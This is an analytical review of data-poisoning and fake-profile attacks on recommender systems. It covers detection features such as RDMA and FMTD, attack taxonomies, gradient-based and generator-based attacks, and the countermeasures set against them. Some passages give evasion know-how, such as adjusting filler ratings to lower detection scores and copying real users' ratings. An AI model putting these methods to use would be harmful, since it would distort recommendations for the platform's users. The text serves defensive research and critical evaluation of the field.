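The segment attack weakens Lam and Riedl's advice that operators prefer item-based systems. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, reports that about ten fake profiles raised an item-based system's predictions by 0.6 points for people who liked horror films. The attack looked unremarkable when averaged over all users. Small segment attacks had less effect on a system that compared each user with groups of like-minded people instead of with individuals or items.

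### Four features of a suspicious profile

A detector cannot easily learn from raw ratings, because most users have rated only a few items and the attacker could target any of thousands of them. Researchers therefore reduce each profile to a few numerical features.

RDMA, short for "rating deviation from mean agreement", measures how much a user disagrees with others, giving more weight to items with few ratings:

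$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i}.$$

The sum covers the $N_u$ items that the user has rated, $\bar r_i$ is an item's mean rating, and $NR_i$ is its number of ratings. A high value is suspicious. Here are three invented profiles with five ratings each:

| Profile | Calculation | RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fake: gives 5 to a target with mean 2 and 10 ratings, and rates four fillers at their means | (3/10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 | 0.06 |
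| Honest: one point off the mean on items with 500 ratings each | (5 × 1/500) / 5 | 0.002 |
| Honest: one point off the mean on items with 10 ratings each | (5 × 1/10) / 5 | 0.1 |

The two honest users disagree with the majority equally often and by the same amount, but the one who likes obscure items scores 50 times as high as the other and higher than the attacker. Any threshold that catches the attacker therefore also flags this honest user. WDMA, a variant that divides by the square of $NR_i$, ranks the three profiles in the same order.

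DegSim, or "degree of similarity", is the average similarity between a profile and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{nearest } k} w_{u,v}.$$

Fake profiles made by the same method tend to resemble each other, so high similarity to the $k$ nearest neighbours is suspicious when $k$ is small. With a large $k$, the comparison includes many honest users, and a long profile of random ratings can stand out because it resembles few of them. Williams used one version with $k=450$ and another with $k=2$. The second version gives less weight to neighbours who share few rated items with the user.

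MeanVar tests whether a profile looks like an average attack. Let $P_u$ be the items the user has rated. For a push attack, the detector treats each item $t$ with the highest possible rating as the target in turn, and measures how closely the remaining ratings follow the item means:

$$\mathrm{MeanVar}_u=\min_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{i\in P_u\setminus\{t\}}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_i)^2}{|P_u|-1}.$$

A low MeanVar is suspicious because real people rarely agree with the majority about everything except one item. The fake profile above scores 0. The honest user who likes obscure items scores 1, assuming at least one of the five ratings is a 5, so MeanVar separates two profiles that RDMA ranks in the wrong order.

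FMTD, the "filler mean target difference", looks for a large contrast within a profile. The detector puts the items with the user's highest rating in one set, $T$, and the rest in another, $F$:

$$\mathrm{FMTD}_u=\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} r_{u,i}-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F} r_{u,i}\right|.$$

To look for nuke attacks, the detector puts the lowest ratings in $T$ rather than the highest. The final score subtracts the average over all users. Before that subtraction, segment and love/hate profiles both score 4, the maximum on a five-point scale. An honest user with ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 scores 1.5. A fake profile with one 5 and fillers averaging 3.6 scores 1.4, so FMTD would not distinguish the two.

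### Which features catch which attacks

Williams measured each feature's information gain, or how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. With 47 fake profiles and 943 honest ones, the maximum possible gain is 0.276. The table gives averages over eight filler sizes from 3% to 100% of the catalogue. It includes a fifth feature, LengthVar, which measures how far the number of ratings in a profile is from the average. The DegSim figures use $k=450$.

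| Feature | Random push | Average push | Bandwagon | Segment | Love/hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| DegSim | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| LengthVar | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |

FMTD reached the maximum against the segment and love/hate attacks, so it separated fake from honest profiles almost perfectly in these tests. It was much weaker against the random and bandwagon attacks, where RDMA did better.

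MeanVar does worst against the average attack, the one it was designed to detect. This is probably because the attacker draws filler ratings from a distribution around each item's mean instead of using the mean itself. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, as in Lam and Riedl's version, MeanVar should average about 1.2, which is not unusually low for an honest user. The four fillers in the RDMA example matched their items' means exactly, which made that profile unrealistically easy for MeanVar to catch.

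LengthVar's high scores also call for some caution. Half of the eight filler sizes were 40% or more, far more than most people rate. But its average score is so close to the maximum that it must also have done well on short profiles, whose length was ordinary. This may be because all the fake profiles in a test had the same number of ratings, which an attacker could easily vary. The features designed around particular attacks generally did worse on short profiles, which are what an average attacker would choose.

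### Supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from profiles labelled as fake or honest. Williams and colleagues used C4.5, which builds a decision tree by choosing thresholds on the features. They gave it two features, FMTD and WDA (RDMA without the division by $N_u$), trained it on segment attacks with a range of filler sizes, and tested it on separate data with a different segment. Against a 1% attack, the detector caught all nine fake profiles and wrongly flagged 0.7 of the 943 honest users on average.

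This is an excellent result on an easy version of the problem. The detector was trained on the same type of attack it faced in the test, and one of its two features was designed for that attack. The researchers generated all the fake profiles themselves and assumed that every original MovieLens profile was honest. An attacker who knew about FMTD could rate the filler items 3 instead of 1, which would cut the score from 4 to 2.

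Williams argues that an attacker who makes such changes will probably need more profiles, and large attacks are easier to notice. The standard attacks work because researchers designed them around the recommendation algorithms, so departing from them is likely to make each profile less effective. This is plausible for hand-made variations, but less convincing for attackers who use optimisation to search for profiles, since the standard attacks may not be the most effective ones.

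Wang and colleagues point out that real sites have few labelled profiles. A semi-supervised detector learns from a small labelled set and from unlabelled profiles. An unsupervised detector needs no labels. It typically groups similar profiles and removes suspicious groups, relying on the same resemblance between fake profiles that DegSim measures. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* represents a user's ratings as several series, one based on deviation from the mean and others on the novelty and popularity of the items. It then applies a wavelet transform, which splits a series into slow trends and sudden changes, to amplify the differences between fake and honest users before clustering. Nguyen and colleagues tabulate many more detectors by the attacks they counter.

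An unsupervised detector can detect an attack that nobody has labelled before, but it relies on the assumption that the unusual group of profiles is the malicious one. This assumption can fail because fans of an obscure series may form just as tight a group.

### Why honest users trigger false alarms

Collaborative filtering is especially useful to people with unusual tastes because it can find others who share them. Williams notes that this also makes fake profiles hard to detect, since an unusual profile may be an attack or may reflect a real person's tastes.

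Honest users' behaviour also changes, and a detector trained on last year's behaviour can mistake the change for an attack. Suppose the honest user with an RDMA of 0.002 becomes interested in obscure documentaries and rates five that have 10 ratings each, each one point away from its mean rating. The user's RDMA rises to 0.051, almost as high as the fake profile's 0.06. A burst of top ratings after a film's release can also look like a push attack.

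False alarms matter more when fake users are rare. The C4.5 detector wrongly flagged only about 0.07% of honest users. On a site with a million users, of whom 100 are fake, the same rate would produce about 740 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all the fakes, only about one in eight flagged accounts would be fake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, only one in a hundred would be.

Removing honest users makes recommendations worse for people with similar tastes. Wang and colleagues argue that detectors tuned to catch nearly every fake profile inevitably delete some normal data and bias the results. With RDMA, removing some honest users can also make others more likely to be flagged. If the detector removes half the people who rated an obscure film, the film's $NR_i$ halves and any given deviation from its mean counts twice as much, so the remaining raters may look more suspicious.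 The film also becomes easier to push.

An operator could instead reduce a profile's influence in proportion to the estimated probability that it is fake. Williams tried this by scaling down the similarities $w_{u,v}$, but got the best results from removing flagged profiles. He also suggests combining evidence across profiles, since a thousand profiles that match an average attack and share a target are probably not a coincidence, though a single match may be. Combined evidence protects eccentric users better than a threshold on a single profile, but it is weakest against small attacks on items with few ratings, where an attacker needs the fewest profiles.

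## A five-dimension taxonomy for recommender systems and its table of countermeasures

Each feature used to detect fake profiles works best against particular attacks, so an operator choosing a defence needs to know which attacks it stops. Nguyen and colleagues tried to provide this information in their 2024 survey. They classified 31 attacks on recommender systems along five dimensions, reviewed 43 countermeasures, and linked the two lists. They call 24 of the attacks "AI-based", because the attacker trains a model to produce the fake behaviour, and the other seven "classic heuristic".

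### Why recommender systems might need their own taxonomy

The survey starts from a general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that Tabassi and colleagues published in 2019. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the attackers' goals in that taxonomy, such as violating a model's integrity or confidentiality, are too general for recommender systems, where attackers mostly want to promote or demote items.

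They also argue that recommender systems are harder to poison than other models. A recommender learns from the relations between many users and many items, so an attacker has to plant many records to change it, whereas changing a single pixel may fool an image classifier. This comparison is unfair because the single-pixel attack they cite alters an image at the time of use, which is evasion, not poisoning. The segment attack on horror fans also succeeded with only about ten fake profiles.

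Their argument about knowledge is more convincing. Attackers of image classifiers often use the model's gradients to design poisoned examples. Recommender systems, however, are usually closed to outsiders, and because of users' privacy concerns, an attacker typically sees only a small part of the ratings. But the same is true of a commercial malware detector, so this doesn't by itself justify a separate taxonomy.

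Someone attacking a recommender may also have several goals, such as promoting their own products while damaging a competitor's. Actions that help one goal can hinder another, and Nguyen and colleagues think attacks with several goals are easier to detect.

The list of what the attacker can fake may be the best reason for a separate taxonomy. It is specific enough for an operator to check against the parts of a real system.

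### The five dimensions

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted; promotion; demotion; manipulation of a group of users or items ("ancillary effect") |
| Knowledge | White-box; grey-box; black-box |
| Impact | Availability; replication; unnoticeability |
| Capability | Fake users; fake ratings; fake co-occurrences; fake links; fake images |
| Approach | Injection; simulation |

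The capabilities correspond to different sources of data. Fake users and fake ratings make up the fake profiles in the attacks already described. A fake co-occurrence makes two items appear to interest the same people. The attacker creates one by adding visits to other items for users already linked to the target. Fake links matter if the system uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which director made which film. These graphs often rely on third-party data, which an attacker may be able to edit. Fake images matter when the system has no ratings for a new item and uses its picture instead.

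Under impact, availability means fake users reduce the model's accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues say can eventually give the attacker complete control. Replication means copying the model by reverse-engineering it, which they consider more severe because the attacker could use the copy to compete with the original system. Unnoticeability means the fake data preserves important characteristics of the real data, so ordinary defences miss it.

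Injection means adding a limited number of fake users and their ratings. In simulation, the attacker trains a surrogate model on data collected from the target system.

Research has concentrated on attacks that use fake users and fake ratings. These make up most of the survey's list, while only one attack uses fake links and only one uses fake images. About two-thirds of the attacks aim at availability alone, and the other third also replicate the model. White-, grey- and black-box attacks are about equally common, though some attacks count under more than one heading. Nguyen and colleagues state that every attack on the list can promote or demote specific items, but elsewhere they describe two of them, FedAttack and UA-FedRec, as untargeted.

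The survey defines attack size and profile size under capability instead of making the attack budget a separate dimension. Its summary of the 31 attacks records only what kinds of data the attacker fakes, not how much, so one attack could require ten fake accounts and another with the same entries could require 10,000.

### Checking the formal definitions

Nguyen and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as one that maximises the recommender's error and eventually makes it useless. Let $R$ be the honest ratings, $R'$ the fake ones, $r_{ui}$ user $u$'s rating of item $i$, and $f(u,i;\theta)$ the model's prediction. Their first formula is

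$$\min_{R'}\ \lVert R'\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad f(u,i;\theta)\ne r_{ui}\ \text{ for every } r_{ui}\in R\cup R'.$$

The goal here is to find the smallest set of fake ratings that makes every prediction wrong, with no minimum error, so a prediction of 3.99 for a rating of 4 counts as wrong. A model that predicts decimals will rarely match any rating exactly even without an attack, and if it matches none, the smallest sufficient set is empty.

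Their alternative uses the loss $\ell$, which measures the error on one rating:

$$\min_{R'}\ \lVert R'\rVert\ \max_{r_{ui}\in R\cup R'}\ \ell\big(f(u,i;\theta),\,r_{ui}\big).$$

The intention is presumably to cause a large error with few fake ratings. As written, though, the attacker minimises the product of the error and the number of fake ratings, which is zero if the attacker does nothing. The maximum also measures only the worst prediction, although the text is about error in general.

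The formula for promotion replaces the second half with the smallest loss on the target item $t$, $\ell(f(u,t;\theta),r_{ut})$. Whether this describes promotion depends on what $r_{ut}$ stands for. Suppose three honest users rated the target 2, 2 and 3, and the loss is the squared error. If $r_{ut}$ stands for these ratings, the total loss is about 0.67 when the model predicts their mean, 2.33, and 22 when it predicts 5. An attacker minimising the loss would then make the predictions more accurate rather than higher.

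Nguyen and colleagues tell the reader to swap "maximise" and "minimise" for demotion. With the same three ratings, predicting 1 gives a loss of 6, so an attacker maximising the loss would prefer a prediction of 5, which would promote the item instead of demoting it. Both formulas make more sense if $r_{ut}$ is the rating the promoting attacker wants. If that rating is 5, minimising the loss raises predictions and maximising it lowers them.

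Another version of the promotion attack requires the prediction for every user and item to equal $r_{ut}$. This would give all items the same score, so the target would have no advantage. The text also refers to users who have already rated the target, but the attacker should influence users who have not, because a recommender suggests items that a user has not yet rated.

The survey distinguishes a crude promotion attack, which distorts the ratings so much that it is easy to detect, from a "resilience" attack, which promotes the target while keeping other recommendations accurate. The formula for the resilience attack correctly adds a term for the error on other ratings.

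None of these formulas states that $\theta$ results from training on the fake ratings. The two-level formula for poisoning in general does. To adapt it to promotion, let $N_t$ be the honest users who haven't rated the target, and let the attacker maximise

$$A(\theta^*)=\frac{1}{|N_t|}\sum_{u\in N_t} f(u,t;\theta^*)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{r_{ui}\in R,\ i\ne t}\ell\big(f(u,i;\theta^*),\,r_{ui}\big)$$

within the budget, where $\theta^*$ minimises the training loss on $R\cup R'$. The first term is the target's average predicted rating among people who might receive it as a recommendation. The second is a penalty for damaging other predictions. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the crude attack, and a positive $\lambda$ gives the less obvious one. For demotion, the first term changes sign. For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the total error instead.

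### Classifying two attacks

The classic attacks on the list include Lam and Riedl's average attack, which gives each filler item a rating around that item's mean. PoisonRec (2020), one of the AI-based attacks, uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker's program tries fake behaviour, receives a reward when it works, and adjusts its strategy. Because there are so many possible actions, the program organises its choices in a tree to narrow the search.

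The survey's definitions lead to the following classification.

| Dimension | Average attack | PoisonRec |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted: promotion or demotion | Targeted: promotion |
| Knowledge | Grey-box: the mean rating of each filler item | Black-box |
| Impact | Availability | Availability |
| Capability | Fake users and fake ratings | Fake users and fake interactions, such as clicks |
| Approach | Injection | Injection |

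The impact row describes neither attack well. Neither copies the victim's model, so replication doesn't apply. The other option is availability, which the survey defines as weakening the model's accuracy, but Lam and Riedl's attacks hardly changed the average prediction error. Both are integrity attacks in the more usual terminology.

The taxonomy leaves out details, such as profile length, that are needed to decide whether to add "unnoticeability". Lam and Riedl's very long profiles would have been easy to notice, but Williams used the same method with much shorter ones.

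The survey also divides attacks into model-agnostic ones, which work against any type of recommender, and model-intrinsic ones, which are designed for a particular type. Nguyen and colleagues put one method, LOKI, in both groups, listing the 2020 paper on it as model-intrinsic and the 2022 paper as model-agnostic. Their online companion list, *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems* (Awesome RecSys Poisoning), does the same. Differences between the two versions may explain this, but a defender who looked up LOKI could reach conflicting conclusions about which systems were at risk.

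### How independent the dimensions are

If an attack had one value on each of the five dimensions, the taxonomy would allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 360 types of attack. The real number is smaller because some dimensions partly determine others.

Knowledge overlaps with capability in this taxonomy. Nguyen and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as someone with limited knowledge who can "merely modify" the ratings by adding a limited number of fake users. The second half of that definition, which concerns what the attacker can change, also fits many black-box attackers, including the one in PoisonRec. It excludes an attacker who knows part of the ratings data but can change only a product photograph. The FAIL model avoids this problem by listing the features an attacker can read separately from those the attacker can write.

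The difference matters for attacks that use knowledge graphs. In KGAttack, one of the attacks on the list, the attacker uses a knowledge graph to design more effective fake profiles, while in another the attacker changes the graph itself. Protecting the graph from unauthorised edits would stop only the second attack.

Knowledge also overlaps with approach. The survey associates injection with limited knowledge and simulation with black-box attackers, who supposedly know too little to inject useful profiles directly. PoisonRec is a counterexample, since its attacker learns which profiles are useful by trying them. Injection and simulation also overlap, because an attacker who uses a surrogate model to design fake data still has to get that data into the real system. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that every attack on the list uses injection in some form, so a defender learns almost nothing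 from knowing that an attack uses it.

The impact dimension includes both outcomes and stealth, so an attack that reduces accuracy and is hard to notice can fall under both availability and unnoticeability. Stealth also appears under goal, in the distinction between crude and resilient promotion. An operator needs to assess an attack's harm separately from whether anyone would notice it, because a modest attack that goes unnoticed for a year may do more damage in total than an obvious one that lasts a day.

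The taxonomy is still useful despite these overlaps, because goal and capability are fairly independent of each other and an operator can use them to rule out attacks. For example, a site that doesn't use item images in its recommendations can ignore fake images, whatever the attacker's goal.

### Linking countermeasures to attacks

Of the 43 countermeasures, 35 detect fake profiles and eight make the recommender more robust without trying to identify them. The survey's text classifies the detectors by their use of labelled profiles, with 11 supervised, two semi-supervised and 22 unsupervised. Its table of detectors is confusing because it labels the supervised ones "agnostic" and the unsupervised ones "intrinsic".

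Nguyen and colleagues connect detectors to attacks through traits, the signs that an attack leaves in the data. They extend a list from an earlier survey by Sundar and colleagues.

| Where the detector looks | Signs of an attack |
|---|---|
| User profiles | Profiles very similar to their neighbours; a small group of near-identical profiles; coordinated behaviour; unusual user attributes |
| Ratings of the target | A sudden peak in the number of ratings; ratings far from the average |
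| Ratings of filler items | Ratings close to each item's average; unusually long profiles |
| Other data | Unusual co-occurrences between items; suspicious groups in a graph of similar users |

The reasoning is that a detector should work against an attack if it looks for a sign that the attack leaves. For example, a detector that examines only ratings can't detect false visits. One listed detector, from 2020, combines the density of a user's ratings with data on which items people visit together, so it is a more plausible defence against fake co-occurrences.

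This reasoning is weak because the attacker may be able to remove the sign. The survey lists unusually long profiles as a sign of attack, but its section on capability says that attackers usually limit the length of their profiles. A detector that relies on length would then miss attacks it is meant to catch.

Two diagrams show the links, one for effective countermeasures and one for attacks that resist them. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the diagrams briefly and name no individual pairs. They conclude that many countermeasures should give some protection against a large number of attacks, because most of them look at users and ratings, and that only a few are weak against specific attacks.

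Their reviews of individual methods contain some more specific verdicts.

| Countermeasure | Attack | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features designed around particular attacks, such as FMTD | Random, average, bandwagon and segment | Effective | Published use in detectors |
| General features, such as RDMA, used alone | Fake profiles in general | Weak, especially when honest users behave unusually | An earlier survey and reasoning about false alarms |
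| Measuring similarity by Euclidean (straight-line) distance | UNAttack, which adds fake neighbours | Effective | A finding from the research that introduced the attack |
| Differential privacy | Not named | Reduces the attacker's success in most cases | Published studies |
| PORE, which limits the effect of fake users | Untargeted; a later sentence says targeted | Effective | Mathematical proof |
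| Most existing defences | FedAttack | Weak | The research on the attack |

The evidence behind these verdicts ranges from a proof to an argument about what a detector would probably confuse. Nguyen and colleagues ran no experiments to compare them, and they acknowledge the lack of a quantitative comparison of the attacks as a limitation. They say the links show which countermeasures "can be expected" to work.

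The dates of the methods suggest that many links depend on reasoning or on later tests. Of the 31 attacks, 24 date from 2020 or later, whereas 31 of the 35 detectors date from 2019 or earlier. In 744 of the 1,085 possible attack-detector pairs (69%), the detector predates 2020 and the attack does not, so the original research on the detector could not normally have included a test against that attack. The attack's inventors may have tested it against older detectors, but they have an incentive to choose ones that it can evade.

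The survey calls only a few countermeasures weak, which is not very reassuring because a missing link could mean either that the defence works or that nobody has tested it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that research on attacks has recently outpaced research on countermeasures, and that modern recommenders probably have vulnerabilities for which no effective countermeasure exists.

The eight prevention methods are harder to link to traits because they don't look for fake profiles. The survey summarises them as adding a penalty to the training loss:

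$$E=L+\lambda R.$$

It defines $R$ as the set of observed ratings, which can't be a penalty, and says the extra term encourages predictions that agree with those ratings. If the observed ratings include fake ones, the term would encourage the model to fit them too. The methods in the review are more useful. One uses robust M-estimators, statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Another learns from rules about which items appear together in many profiles.

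Nguyen and colleagues also match techniques to general difficulties that defenders face. They mention finding and removing outliers when a system is open to the public, models that adapt over time when honest users' tastes change, and methods that give rare cases more weight because fake users are rare. These matches concern the conditions in which a defence has to work, whereas the five dimensions describe the attacker. An operator needs both, because a detector that recognises the right attack can still fail when honest users change their habits.

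Another gap is that most detectors find an attack only after it has done damage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking for preparations, for instance by verifying new accounts with suspicious attributes before counting their interactions. None of the five dimensions describes what an attacker does before adding the fake data, so the taxonomy is little help in choosing what to monitor at that stage.

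### Two rival schemes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, reviewed 45 papers and divided attacks into three classes:

- Component-specific attacks exploit a particular kind of input data, type of recommender or training objective.
- Goal-driven attacks aim to degrade the whole system, manipulate particular items or users, or do both.
- Capability-probing attacks test what is possible when the attacker has limited knowledge or resources, or has to avoid detection.

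All three classes use the two-level formula, but the important symbols differ. For component-specific attacks, they are the data, the victim model and its training loss. For goal-driven attacks, the important symbol is the function the attacker maximises. For capability-probing attacks, they are the limited malicious data and the attacker's knowledge.

Every attack needs all of these elements, so the classes overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the classes differ in focus. The scheme is therefore better for sorting research papers by the question they investigate than for sorting attacks. It does not classify defences, but it comes with ARLib, a software library that initially included 15 attacks. ARLib could help a defender more directly than a class label because it makes it easier to test attacks under the same conditions.

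Five of the same six researchers also worked on *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, which appeared a few months later and largely avoids the overlap. It describes four stages in planning an attack, and an attack has a place in each:

1. Choose a goal, either degrading the system or manipulating particular items.
2. Assess the available knowledge, the cost and the need to stay hidden.
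3. Analyse the victim's architecture, which can be centralised, with the data on one server, or decentralised, with users' data on their own devices.
4. Poison either the data or the model's gradients.

The stages are not fully independent. The choice in the third stage affects the options in the fourth, because gradient poisoning in this scheme means uploading malicious gradients when a system combines training results from many devices. However, unlike the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, this one treats cost as a separate consideration and distinguishes the need to stay hidden from the attacker's goal.

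It divides defences into filtering, which is another name for sanitisation, and robust training. Filtering includes supervised detection, clustering, and methods that estimate how trustworthy each record is. Robust training includes having several models improve one another, learning how much weight to give each example, and adding information such as text or images. Its formula for the defender is

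$$\Theta^*=\arg\min_\Theta L_{rec}(D',X),\qquad D'=f_{filter}(D),\qquad X=f_{robust}(D),$$

where $D$ is the original data, $D'$ is the filtered data and $X$ is the extra information used in robust training, such as a confidence level for each record.

Taken literally, the formula means that the defender calculates $X$ from the unfiltered data, so when the two defences are combined, fake profiles that the filter removes could still distort the confidence levels. Calculating $X$ from $D'$ instead would avoid this, but the filter's mistakes would then affect robust training.

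The architecture stage links attacks to defences most directly. When users' data stays on their devices, a central operator can't inspect individual profiles or use detectors that need them. The five-dimension taxonomy has no equivalent entry, although the survey discusses attacks on decentralised systems separately.

Hongzhi Yin co-wrote all three surveys, so some agreement between their schemes is unsurprising. They still use some terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues use "hybrid" for attacks on a group of users or items, while Wang and colleagues use it for attacks that both degrade the system and manipulate particular items.

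### One attack in all three schemes

PoisonRec shows what a defender can learn from each scheme.

| Scheme | Where PoisonRec belongs | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions | Targeted, black-box, fake users and interactions, injection | Keeping the model secret isn't enough; control the creation of accounts and look for coordinated behaviour |
| Three classes | Component-specific, because it exploits data about the order of users' actions | Examine sequences of actions as well as totals and averages |
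| Four stages | Targeted manipulation with limited knowledge, through data poisoning of a centralised system | The operator can filter the data before training, and can make fake accounts more expensive |

The most specific advice in this case comes from the classification by Wang and colleagues. Features such as RDMA and FMTD ignore the order in which a user rated items, so a detector that uses only them discards the information most relevant to the attack. The five-dimension taxonomy hides this difference because it groups click sequences with other fake interactions. However, the label "component-specific" does not indicate that PoisonRec works without knowledge of the victim's model.

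All three schemes leave out the feedback that PoisonRec depends on. Its program learns from a reward, so the attacker has to find out how the system responds to the fake users. An operator might therefore slow the attack by limiting how often new accounts can see updated recommendations, or by delaying the effect of their actions. The NIST taxonomy includes the ability to query a model among the attacker's capabilities. The five capabilities that Nguyen and colleagues list are all ways of adding false data, so a defender who used only that list could overlook the feedback that makes the false data effective.

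## Learned attacks on recommender systems and defences built into training

The random, average and bandwagon attacks follow fixed recipes, so a defender who knows the recipe can design a feature to detect it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* gives this predictability as one reason researchers moved to learned attacks. In these, the attacker specifies a goal and a computer searches for the fake profiles that best achieve it. The search may rely on the equations of the victim's model, on examples of real users, or on the recommendations the system displays.

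### Gradient attacks on matrix factorisation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, applied the two-level formula to matrix factorisation. Their white-box attacker, meant as a worst case, knows the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. The budget is a fixed share of fake users, each with at most $B$ ratings. The attack works as follows:

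1. Give each fake user $B$ randomly chosen items and random ratings.
2. Train the model on the honest and fake ratings together.
3. Calculate how a small change in each fake rating would affect the attacker's objective.
4. Move the fake ratings in the direction that helps the attacker, and cut back any that leave the rating scale.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ratings stop changing.

For the third step, Li and colleagues adapt the method of the early attacks on support vector machines and approximate the effect from the equations that hold when training has finished. As before, $a_u$ is the list of numbers for user $u$ and $b_i$ the list for item $i$. If the users' lists stay fixed, a small increase in fake user $f$'s rating of item $i$ moves the item's list at the rate

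$$\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial r_{f,i}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{v\ \text{rated}\ i}a_v a_v^{\top}\Big)^{-1}a_f,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large values and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every person who rated the item adds to the sum, and the inverse turns a larger sum into a smaller movement. Suppose that each list contains a single number, that every user's number is 1 and that the penalty is negligible. Raising a fake rating by one star then raises everyone's predicted rating by 0.1 if the item has ten ratings, but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This agrees with Lam and Riedl's finding that films with few ratings are the easiest to attack.

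The same procedure can serve different goals if its objective is changed. The objective is the total change in the system's predictions for an availability attack and the predicted rating of chosen items for an integrity attack. An attacker can also combine the two objectives, with a negative weight on the total change, to promote an item unobtrusively, as in the "resilience" attack.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. It increased prediction error, or raised a chosen film's average predicted rating, by more than fake users with random ratings did. However, the attack's fake users also rated randomly chosen films, whereas real people mostly rate popular ones. A t-test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, distinguished the fake users from honest ones by which films they rated.

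A second version of the attack also rewards fake ratings for staying close to each film's normal mean and spread. It did slightly less damage, and the t-test no longer found a clear difference. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because Li and colleagues used the same test to choose the balance between damage and resemblance. The test also compares whole groups of users, while a detector can examine accounts one by one.

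Later attacks needed less information or had a more realistic goal. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) targets systems that recommend a short list of items, and identifies the users with the most influence over a target item's place on that list. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports an attack on neural networks that still worked when the attacker saw only some of the ratings and didn't know the network's architecture. The attack also worked when the system used a detector based on rating scores.

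### Fake profiles modelled on real users

The augmented shilling attack (AUSH) starts from real users' profiles. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can see users' ratings, which many sites publish, but knows nothing about the recommendation model.

The attacker picks a real user and copies a sample of that person's ratings as fillers. A neural network called the generator then adds ratings for a few selected items, such as popular films in the target item's genre. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these fake profiles from real ones, while the generator learns to produce profiles that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Training also rewards the generator for matching the real user's ratings of the selected items and for rating those items highly, which brings the fake profile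 closer to people who like them. Finally, the attacker gives the target item the highest rating.

Lin and colleagues used 50 fake profiles per attack on three datasets: ML-100K, the MovieLens data that Williams used (943 users); FilmTrust (780 users); and Amazon ratings of car products (2,928 users). On ML-100K, the fake profiles equalled about 5% of the number of honest users and had 94 ratings each. The table shows the percentage of ML-100K users whose top ten recommendations included the target after the attack. The first two systems in the table use matrix factorisation, the second with a neural network. The other two are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct a user's or an item's ratings.

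| Attack | Matrix factorisation | Neural matrix factorisation | User autoencoder | Item autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 18.5 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| Average | 17.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Bandwagon | 12.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Segment | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

AUSH had a large advantage against the user autoencoder, but the average attack did about as well in two of the four columns. On the car products, the segment attack did better than AUSH against both autoencoders (22% versus 0.5%, and 98% versus 90%). Two general-purpose generators of realistic data did worse than AUSH and often had almost no effect, so resembling real users is not enough to make an attack work.

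### Detection rates for generated profiles

Most of the hand-designed features for detecting fake profiles should do badly against AUSH, because its filler ratings are a real person's ratings. MeanVar and FMTD will be about the same as they are for that person. RDMA does reflect the target rating, but the effect is smaller in a long profile. The target rating that gave the earlier five-item fake profile an RDMA of 0.06 would add only 0.003 to the RDMA of a profile with 94 ratings.

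Lin and colleagues found that an unsupervised detector did worse against AUSH than against the older attacks. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) reports results for AUSH and a successor, Leg-UP, which trains its generator directly on how well the profiles promote the target in a surrogate model. Each attack used 50 fake profiles.

| Data | AUSH profiles detected | Share of flagged users who were fake | Leg-UP profiles detected | Share of flagged users who were fake |
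|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K | 18% | 15% | 36% | 33% |
| FilmTrust | 32% | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Car products | 7% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

On ML-100K, these rates mean that the detector found about nine of the 50 AUSH profiles and wrongly flagged about 51 honest users, so an operator who deleted every flagged account would remove mostly honest users. The detector found more than a third of Leg-UP's profiles on two of the three datasets, although the paper calls them "virtually undetectable".

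On ML-100K, the detector found most of the profiles from the older attacks, but on the car products it performed poorly against almost every attack, including the hand-designed ones. Profiles in that test had only four fillers, so the detector had little to examine. The low rates in the last row are therefore weak evidence of any advantage for learned attacks.

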